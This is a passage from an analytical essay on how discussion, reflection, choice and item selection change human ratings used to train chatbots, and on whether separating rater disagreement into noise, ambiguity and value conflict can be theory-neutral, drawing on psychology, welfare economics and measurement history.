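Raters may change their preferences before any discussion begins. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 1,173 Americans, who read a short briefing on one of three policies and gave their opinion on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, one group watched an irrelevant video, a second answered written questions about their reasons and the opposing view, and a third covered the same topics with an AI chatbot instructed to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their mind.

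When the researchers asked again, 17.4% of the video group had changed their score, compared with 23.0% of the people who wrote and 30.1% of those who talked to the chatbot. Here too, many scores changed without any relevant intervention. The people who wrote also held slightly more extreme positions than the video group, so private reflection can widen a disagreement that a developer hoped to resolve.

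Participants then discussed the policy in groups of three. The gap between the most extreme members narrowed by 0.37 points in the video groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.56 in the chatbot groups. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far from their first answers, 0.73 to 0.79 points on average. The chatbot seems to have brought forward some of the change that would otherwise have come during discussion.

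Asking people for reasons can change even simple preferences. In *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with expert tasters' ratings when they simply tasted the jams, but only 0.11 when they analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be why they like a jam.

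The experts' ranking is a questionable standard, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike has made no mistake. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues (1993) instead measured the students' own satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first explained their reasons were less satisfied with their choice weeks later. A developer who asks raters to explain their votes before voting again may therefore move them either towards or away from what they would like on reflection.

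Making a choice may itself change a person's preferences. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, choose one of two that they had rated similarly, and rate them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify a choice. If so, a rater's first vote can strengthen the preference that her second vote is supposed to measure.

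In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the same pattern would appear even if preferences never changed. Suppose a rater's real liking is 6.4 for the list and 5.6 for the rejection, but she first scores both at 6. She chooses the list because she likes it more. If her second scores are the more accurate 6.4 and 5.6, her choice will seem to have widened the gap, when it actually reflected a difference missing from her first scores. Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. These people's scores also spread apart in the direction of their later choice, which could not have caused the spread.

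Later researchers used that order as a control and subtracted its effect. In a meta-analysis, Enisman and colleagues (2021) concluded that a moderate effect of choice remained. So choosing probably changes preferences, but by less than the early experiments suggested.

### Two Estonian raters who were only asked again

A similar statistical trap affects repeated ratings. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. The correlation between their scores for these texts rose from no more than 0.24 in the first round to 0.68 in the second. This was higher than the correlations between each person's own first and second scores, which were 0.58 and 0.42.

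Gailit and colleagues report no discussion between the rounds and no new definition of subjectivity, although the two seem to have moved to a shared view. The raters also said they didn't remember their earlier scores. The most important change was in the selection of texts, because the researchers had picked 220 of the 250 for having one rater's score more than 50 points from the average of the other two.

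A simple calculation shows the effect of such a selection. Suppose that two raters have the same view of every text and never change it, and that each score is this view plus an independent, normally distributed error. If the views have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.6, the two raters' scores correlate at $1/(1 + 0.6)$, or about 0.63, across all texts. This matches the correlation between the two Estonian raters on the full 1,000 texts.

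Now keep only the 22% of texts with the largest gaps between the two scores. In this subset the variance of the gap roughly triples. The first-round errors have a variance of 1.2 instead of 0.6, and a covariance of −0.6 because they tend to point in opposite directions. When the raters score these texts again, they make fresh errors with the usual variance. The correlations are therefore

$$\text{first round: } \frac{1 - 0.6}{1 + 1.2} \approx 0.18 \qquad \text{second round: } \frac{1}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.63$$

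$$\text{same rater, across rounds: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1.2)(1 + 0.6)}} \approx 0.53$$

| Correlation on the selected texts | Calculation with fixed, shared views | Estonian raters |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, first round | 0.18 | At most 0.24 |
| Between raters, second round | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Same rater, across rounds | 0.53 | 0.58 and 0.42 |

The calculation simplifies the real selection, which used three raters and included 30 texts with less disagreement. Still, it reproduces the surprising pattern without assuming that any rater changed their mind. The raters appear inconsistent with themselves because the researchers chose texts on which the first scores were unusually far apart.

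Selection may be only part of the explanation. A fourth person later scored all 1,000 texts. Her scores weren't used to choose the subset, so the calculation predicts a correlation of about 0.63 between them and the two raters' second-round scores. The correlations were only 0.42 and 0.40, although on the full dataset she agreed with the original raters about as well as they agreed with one another. Either she judged these difficult texts differently, or something about the second round made the other two agree more.

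The mix of texts is one possible reason the two returning raters agreed. They scored the 250 texts in a single batch, most of them contested, whereas she saw the same texts scattered among 750 others. One returning rater said that after several subjective texts in a row they began to look for signs of objectivity, and so scored the next text lower. The order was random for each person, but both returning raters were still judging each text among an unusually contested set. They could have agreed for this reason without understanding the texts more clearly or changing their values.

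### Thirty items out of a hundred

In a hypothetical experiment, a developer has 200 items on which four raters split two against two, with different raters for each item. She randomly picks 100 for the raters to discuss before voting again. For comparison, the raters of the other 100 vote again without discussion. Forty of the discussed items become unanimous, and ten of the others do.

The ten are a reason for caution, because nobody explained or discussed anything. Raters who slip, guess or have only a vague sense of how to weigh the considerations can answer differently the second time, especially on items like these, which the developer chose because their votes were split.

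The difference of 30 is an estimate of how many more items become unanimous after discussion than after a second vote. With 100 items in each set, chance could move this estimate by about 11 in either direction. It is also a net figure, because discussion might prevent agreement on some items that a second vote would have made unanimous. Leaving chance aside, between 30 and 40 of the discussed items became unanimous but would have stayed split after a second vote.

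She can't conclude that the 30 items on which raters came to agree were all ambiguous. On some, a rater may have explained what the prompt meant. On others, one rater may have persuaded the rest, two may have given in to end the conversation, or all four may have settled on a way of weighing the trade-off that none of them had before. She also can't conclude that the 60 items that stayed split are all value conflicts, since some groups may never have discovered that they were reading the prompt differently.

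Private ratings would remove some of these possibilities. The 40 unanimous votes might have been cast in front of the group, so the developer could ask the raters to vote once more, alone and with no one else able to see the answer. She could then repeat the private vote after a month. Suppose she gets these results:

| When the raters voted | Unanimous after discussion | Unanimous without discussion | Difference |
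|---|---|---|---|
| Straight away, in front of the group if they had one | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Straight away, in private | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| A month later, in private | 26 | 10 | 16 |

The first drop suggests that raters agreed publicly on about eight items without being convinced. The second drop suggests that some private agreement was short-lived. But the items that remain aren't all ambiguous, because a good argument can change someone's values for longer than a month. A rater may also forget a clarification and return to her original reading.

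To find out whether readings changed, the developer needs paraphrase checks. Each rater says what she thinks the user meant by "physically discipline" before the first vote and again after the discussion, perhaps by choosing between hitting and any correction by touch. Suppose that on 12 of the 26 lasting agreements, the raters began with different readings and ended with the same one, while on the other 14 they read the prompt alike from the start. Different readings can't explain their initial disagreement on those 14, so the developer can attribute at most 12 of the 26 to ambiguity in the prompt.

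Even for those 12, talking may have persuaded the raters as well as changed their reading. The developer could check by asking raters, before they talk, how they would vote under each reading. If all four reject the list when "discipline" means hitting and accept it when it means a hand on the collar, the difference in readings is enough to explain their split. This check wouldn't show why they read the phrase differently, which may depend on their values.

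These checks can also change how people rate. Choosing between two paraphrases may make a rater notice a meaning she had missed, and the experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues suggests that a few minutes of structured reflection can change people's opinions. The developer should give the same checks to the raters who don't discuss the items, and leave a third set of items without checks to measure how much the checks themselves change the ratings.

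### Are considered preferences the ones that count?

A defender of deliberation could accept all of this and deny that it is a problem, because first answers are often hasty. If a rater picks the list, learns from someone else that hitting tends to make dogs fearful, and changes her vote, she has improved her judgement, and a company would have good reason to train its chatbot on the second vote. Supporters of deliberative democracy similarly argue that public opinion is better informed and more reflective after a well-run discussion. On this view, considered preferences are the ones that should count, and a developer who worries about contamination is protecting answers that people would rather replace.

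This defence is convincing when people learn a relevant fact or notice something they had overlooked, but weaker when they give in to a majority. The poster experiment is also a reason not to assume that more thought always leads to a preference the person will be happier with.

Even where the defence succeeds, the second vote measures the raters' considered preferences, not how ambiguous the item was in the first vote. Calling a split ambiguous means claiming that the raters would have agreed in the first vote if they had understood the item in the same way. Finn and Eve did understand the prompt in the same way when they first voted, but they disagreed about what mattered. They agreed later because Finn persuaded Eve to care more about safety, not because a misunderstanding was cleared up. A developer who wants considered preferences can train on the second votes, but she can't also claim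 that the splits that disappeared show how much ambiguity there was before.

The difference matters in practice because most of the chatbot's users won't have taken part in the discussion. A user who feels as Eve did at first may find the rejection unhelpful, and the developer can't foresee this from a dataset that records only the final agreement.

A considered preference may also depend on who a person deliberates with. In the college event, where the organisers randomly assigned people to groups, Goyal and colleagues found that opinions moved with the support expressed in each group. Someone who ended up supporting a proposal might have opposed it in a different group. Averaging over many possible discussions is a reasonable response, but the average describes the opinions that deliberation tends to produce rather than those people held beforehand.

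The defender could try to keep both claims by arguing that discussion uncovers a view the rater held all along, much as Plott thought practice uncovers consistent preferences. Researchers could partly test this by giving the same split item to many separate groups and varying who speaks first and which arguments come up early. If raters who start with similar votes usually reach the same private verdict, they may have had an underlying view to uncover, though every group might also have come across the same persuasive argument. If the verdict usually follows the first speaker, the discussion is probably forming the raters' preferences.

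## Whether any decomposition is theory-neutral

A developer who trains on the answers raters give after a discussion has decided that the ratings should measure considered preferences. Another developer might want to know what raters think before discussion. The two could disagree about how much of the variation in the same ratings is noise. If no evidence can settle their disagreement, the split into noise, ambiguity and value conflict isn't theory-neutral, because anyone who uses it first needs an account of what a rater truly prefers.

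### The choice of target

The argument against neutrality has five steps:

1. Noise is a departure from a target. An answer can only miss if there is something it should have matched.
2. A rater's answer has several possible targets. They include the answer she gives today, her average answer over the long run, the answer she would give after reflection, and the answer her group gives.
3. A developer can't tell from the ratings alone which target is the right one.
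4. So the developer has to choose a target before measuring the noise, and the amount of noise depends on that choice.
5. Ambiguity and value conflict are what remain after the developer has removed the noise, so their size depends on the same choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports step 3, because it shows that even a complete record of someone's behaviour fits any account of what she wants.

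Suppose Hana scores the list of ways to discipline a pet once a week for ten weeks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Her scores are 6, 7, 6, 8, 7, 5, 6, 5, 6 and 4, which average 6. Other raters give the list an average of 7. After the tenth week, Hana spends an hour reading about how dogs respond to punishment, thinks it over and settles on 3. If we measure noise as the mean squared distance between her ten scores $x_i$ and a target $t$, we get

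$$\text{noise}(t) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(x_i - t)^2 = 1.2 + (6 - t)^2$$

where 1.2 is the variance of her scores. The last column of the table assumes that she always gives the rejection a 5.

| Target | Value | Noise in her ten scores | Reply she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 6 | 1.2 | List |
| Group's average | 7 | 2.2 | List |
| Today's answer | 4 | 5.2 | Rejection |
| Answer after reflection | 3 | 10.2 | Rejection |

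The largest figure is more than eight times the smallest, and the preferred reply changes too. Her latest score, 4, is exactly right if the target is today's answer, but no score is further off if the target is her long-run average.

The average of any set of scores always has the smallest mean squared distance from them. Choosing Hana's average, 6, as the target therefore leaves the least noise, but that is no evidence that 6 is what she really thinks.

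A better objection to the table is that only the 1.2 is noise and the rest is bias. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein measure noise this way, as spread around an average. An auditor can calculate that spread without knowing the right answer, but still has to decide which answers were attempts at the same target. Suppose Hana adopted a dog after the fifth week. Her first five scores average 6.8 and her last five average 5.2. Measured around these two averages, the noise falls to 0.56, and the other 0.64 counts as a change of mind. If we define her view as whatever she thinks on the day, there is no noise.

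Evidence could help with part of this decision. Learning about the dog would give us a good reason to treat the two periods separately. But if Hana scored the list lower whenever she was gloomy, we could be certain of the pattern and still disagree about whether her mood distorted her view or briefly changed it.

### A rational agent inside a faulty shell

Economists have argued for years about a similar problem. When people's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this practice in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which distracts the agent and distorts its decisions. The economist's task is then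 to infer the agent's preferences despite these distortions.

In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had just received a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Everyone would leave with either a mug or some money, so the difference seems irrational. But we can't tell from the difference whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

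To test the idea of an inner agent, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If nothing settles how to weigh health against enjoyment, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning.

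If rationality required a person to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference to fill the gap, and we would have no reason to think that Joe had held it all along. Similarly, if a rater's trade-off weight is vague, a developer could remove every slip and misreading from her ratings without finding an exact weight. According to a post on a London School of Economics blog, in such cases we should presume that each of a person's inconsistent choices reflects a permissible way of trading off what matters to her, unless we have specific grounds for calling one a mistake.

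Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who ends up on a more expensive tariff has almost certainly made a mistake, because we can safely assume that people prefer to pay less. Some rating errors are also clear. A rater who misses the word "not" in the rejection has misread it, whatever she thinks about dogs. The criticism applies to harder cases, where there is no basis for ranking the options except the person's own judgement.

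Purification also has defenders. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, reasoning well) from structural rationality (roughly, holding attitudes that fit together), and bases its defence of purification on structural rationality, which requires no inner agent. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also answers the inner-agent objection. But even if purification can do without an inner agent, a demand for coherence wouldn't give Hana a target preference, because she would be equally coherent whether she always preferred the list or always preferred the rejection.

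Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest alternative, which they call regularisation. Suppose an economist's model of unemployment requires every job seeker to have one home. Some people have two homes and others have none, so the economist assigns each person a single location, without claiming to have discovered where they truly live. Similarly, a developer could record Hana's score as 6 without claiming to have discovered her true score.

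### Welfare without true preferences

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid the question of what people truly want. They start from choices, and separate the options from the "ancillary conditions" of a choice. These are features of the situation that may affect what a person does but that an outsider choosing on her behalf would treat as irrelevant, such as which option she saw first. They then define a relation $P^*$:

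$$x \mathrel{P^*} y \quad\text{if the person never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available}$$

Suppose a rater sometimes picks the list and sometimes the rejection, but never picks the evasive reply when either of the others is available. Then the list and the rejection both rank above the evasive reply, and neither ranks above the other. A developer could train the chatbot to avoid the evasive reply without deciding which of the rater's other votes were mistakes.

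Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking can't form a circle. If the list ranked above the rejection, the rejection above the evasive reply, and the evasive reply above the list, a person facing all three could never choose any of them, because each would have another above it. But she has to choose one. The proof needs choices from sets of every size, and they warn that circles can return if the data contain only choices between two options, which is the kind of data most reward models learn from.

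The word "never" also makes the relation fragile. If a rater clicks the wrong reply 2% of the time and compares the list with the evasive reply fifty times, there is a 64% chance that she makes at least one mistake, which would be enough to erase the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside "suspect" choices, made when the person failed to take in the available information. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the street after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. To use this remedy, a developer needs a theory of when raters pay attention. That theory is at least empirical, so tests of attention and understanding can support or refute it.

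Other decisions are harder to base on evidence. Suppose someone prefers one option when choosing a day ahead and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation is weaker in advance, and others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," so they keep both choices and leave the options unranked.

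We might instead follow the person's most common choice. Seven of Hana's ten scores favour the list, two are ties and one favours the rejection. Bernheim and Rangel object that the count depends on which situations we include and how finely we divide them, and that a person may judge best in a rare situation.

In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) measured how much $P^*$ leaves unranked, using 102 students' choices between payment plans and the grocery purchases of 1,193 people who lived alone. About half of the students and all of the shoppers were inconsistent. Even for them, $P^*$ narrowed each set of options to about 1.3 on average in both datasets. This is good evidence that $P^*$ can be useful despite its caution.

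$P^*$ may be less useful for difficult ratings. In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, most people contradicted themselves on at least one of the repeated pairs, so $P^*$ would leave that pair unranked. Half of the repeated pairs were meant to be controversial, but developers also care most about difficult pairs, since they rarely need help to see that a useless chatbot reply is worse than a good one.

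In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim writes that he no longer completely agrees with all of his earlier positions, including some from his work with Rangel. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) report in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* that there is still no consensus on the problem, and argue that theorists should be explicit about the values behind their methods.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

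Machine-learning researchers divide a model's uncertainty in a way that resembles the split between noise and everything else. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to come from randomness in the world, so no amount of data would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to come from a lack of knowledge, so more data should reduce it.

We usually call a coin toss random, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this example that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is unambiguous only within a particular model. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that, in practice, researchers can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty by measuring additional features.

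For example, suppose half of all raters take "physically discipline" to mean hitting, and 90% of them pick the rejection. Among the other half, 90% pick the list. A model with no information about the raters can only predict a 50% chance of each vote, with a variance of 0.25. If the developer also records how each rater reads the phrase, the variance falls to 0.09, because most of the apparent randomness was a predictable difference between the two groups.

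*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes two schools of thought that disagree about how to classify the uncertainty that results from fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. One school calls it aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while the other says it isn't aleatoric because a curve could.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a way of collecting data. Some uncertainty about the facts will remain after any number of samples from the usual source but disappear with a single sample from another. For example, if each rater votes only once, adding more raters can't distinguish random voting from a split between two groups with firm views, but having the same raters vote again can.

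Some uncertainty may not depend on the chosen model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that much practical uncertainty does, but distinguishes it from randomness that a fundamental physical theory treats as basic. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people rate chatbot replies. Jenke and King attribute unstable survey answers to "intrinsic human stochasticity", but the term refers to what their experiments left unexplained, and researchers with better measurements may later explain some of it.

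The parallel with ratings is useful but incomplete. In machine learning, people usually agree that the model should predict the next label, and they dispute how to classify the remaining errors. With ratings, people also disagree about whether the label is what they want. If a model could predict every vote a rater will ever cast, including those she casts by accident, it would have no uncertainty left, but a developer still couldn't tell from its predictions which votes to ignore.

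### How thermometers earned trust

Dependence on theory isn't enough to discredit a measurement. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang (not Ruth Chang, who wrote about parity) describes a circular problem that early physicists faced. A thermometer works only if its liquid expands evenly as it warms. To test this, they needed to know the real temperature, which they could learn only from a thermometer.

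If you mark mercury, alcohol and water thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between into 100 equal degrees, their readings differ between those points. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault chose between types of thermometer using little theory. He required thermometers of the same type to give the same readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures matched closely, so he chose air. Later theories of heat let physicists correct even the air thermometer.

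Researchers who study ratings could copy Regnault by asking for a choice between two replies in five ways and a matching judgement in five ways, then checking which format gives more consistent trade-off weights. Different formats may also agree. For instance, any reasonable method would probably favour the same patient in the uncontroversial kidney pairs.

Methods can disagree when people have to make trade-offs. In the road safety study, choosing favoured one programme and matching favoured the other. Regnault would have looked for a fault in one of the instruments, because he could reasonably assume that both were meant to measure the same temperature. But if people form the weight they give each consideration when they hear the question, there may be no single weight for the two formats to measure.

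Agreement can also mislead, as with the students' bids for keyboards, which were orderly even though they depended on an arbitrary number. Physicists could check their temperature measurements further because temperature also helped them predict how gases and engines would behave. We could trust a preference measure for similar reasons if it predicted which chatbot people kept using or which answers they were still happy with a year later.

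But we can't use these checks to choose a target. A weather forecaster can report the air temperature or the wind chill, which estimates how cold the air feels on bare skin. Both rest on theories that evidence can correct, and scientists have revised the wind chill formula. Someone worried about frozen pipes needs the air temperature, while someone dressing for a walk may prefer the wind chill. Better thermometers wouldn't show that either one is the real temperature for every purpose.

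Interpreting Hana's ratings depends on both empirical assumptions and a value judgement. A developer can test whether her memory made her weekly scores too similar, and whether another hour of reading, with different material, would lead her to 3 again. Whether a chatbot should serve Hana as she is today or as she would be after reading about dogs is a value judgement. Evidence can inform it, such as the finding that students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with the poster they took home, but someone still has to decide how much later satisfaction matters.

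### Keep the split, grade it, relativise it or drop it

One response is that the split is real and researchers only need better data. The three pet stories differ in their facts, so we could tell them apart if we knew everything that happened in the raters' heads, even though we can't from four votes. Repeated questions and paraphrase checks have already separated cases that once looked identical, so it would be rash to assume that progress will stop. But each pet story includes a clear fact about what the raters meant to do. In Hana's case, we know all her scores, what she concluded after reflection and what her group thinks, and we still have four figures for her noise. It's hard to see what further fact about her would make one of them the right figure for every purpose.

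The difference could instead be a matter of degree, so that a rating can be partly noise and partly a reflection of values. This suits vague weights because it doesn't force a wavering vote into one category. But the shares are hard to calculate. Noise makes up all of the variation in Hana's scores if she held one view throughout, 47% if she changed her mind once, and none if her view changed every week. The shares may also total more than 100%, as in the shelter volunteer's disagreement, where wording and values would each get 100%.

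A more practical view is that the split depends on the decision at hand. If a company hires Hana to apply a written policy, her ratings are meant to reflect that policy, but if it wants to personalise her chatbot, her own answers matter more. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor may reasonably adjust the answers to fit a standard model of decision-making, without claiming that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along. On this view, a developer can correct ratings for a stated purpose in the same way.

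The developer also chooses the purpose, so a company that wants a permissive chatbot could take its most lenient raters as the target and call Hana's low scores noise. Making developers state the target before they see the ratings, and keep the original answers for anyone with a different purpose, would expose a self-serving choice. But it wouldn't show who has the right to make that choice, and the raters and users affected by it may have no say.

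In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it embodies the plurality of human values, rather than treat it mainly as a problem to solve or a means to better models. They recommend recruiting a wider range of raters, publishing each person's ratings and collecting several kinds of feedback. Where only one decision is possible, they suggest following courts, which issue a single ruling but record dissenting opinions. They also say that ties are not noise, since some options may be incomparable.

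Their proposal would protect minorities from developers who are too quick to treat disagreement as error, and would let later researchers apply a different target. But if all variation were valuable, a developer could improve a dataset by writing a confusing question. Xu and colleagues avoid this conclusion by excluding annotation errors, such as careless labels and misunderstood instructions. They therefore still have to separate error from legitimate variation, which they acknowledge remains difficult. They cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that pure annotation error accounts for less than 25% of disagreements, but that study's list of causes had no category for raters' careless mistakes.

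In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a hundred people read that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said it does, 17 said it might or might not, and one said the two statements contradict each other. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different interpretations of how electronics relates to technological advances. That plausibly explains the 17 votes, but it is hard to find an interpretation that would explain the single vote for contradiction. To decide whether to keep that vote, a developer has to judge whether it was a slip.
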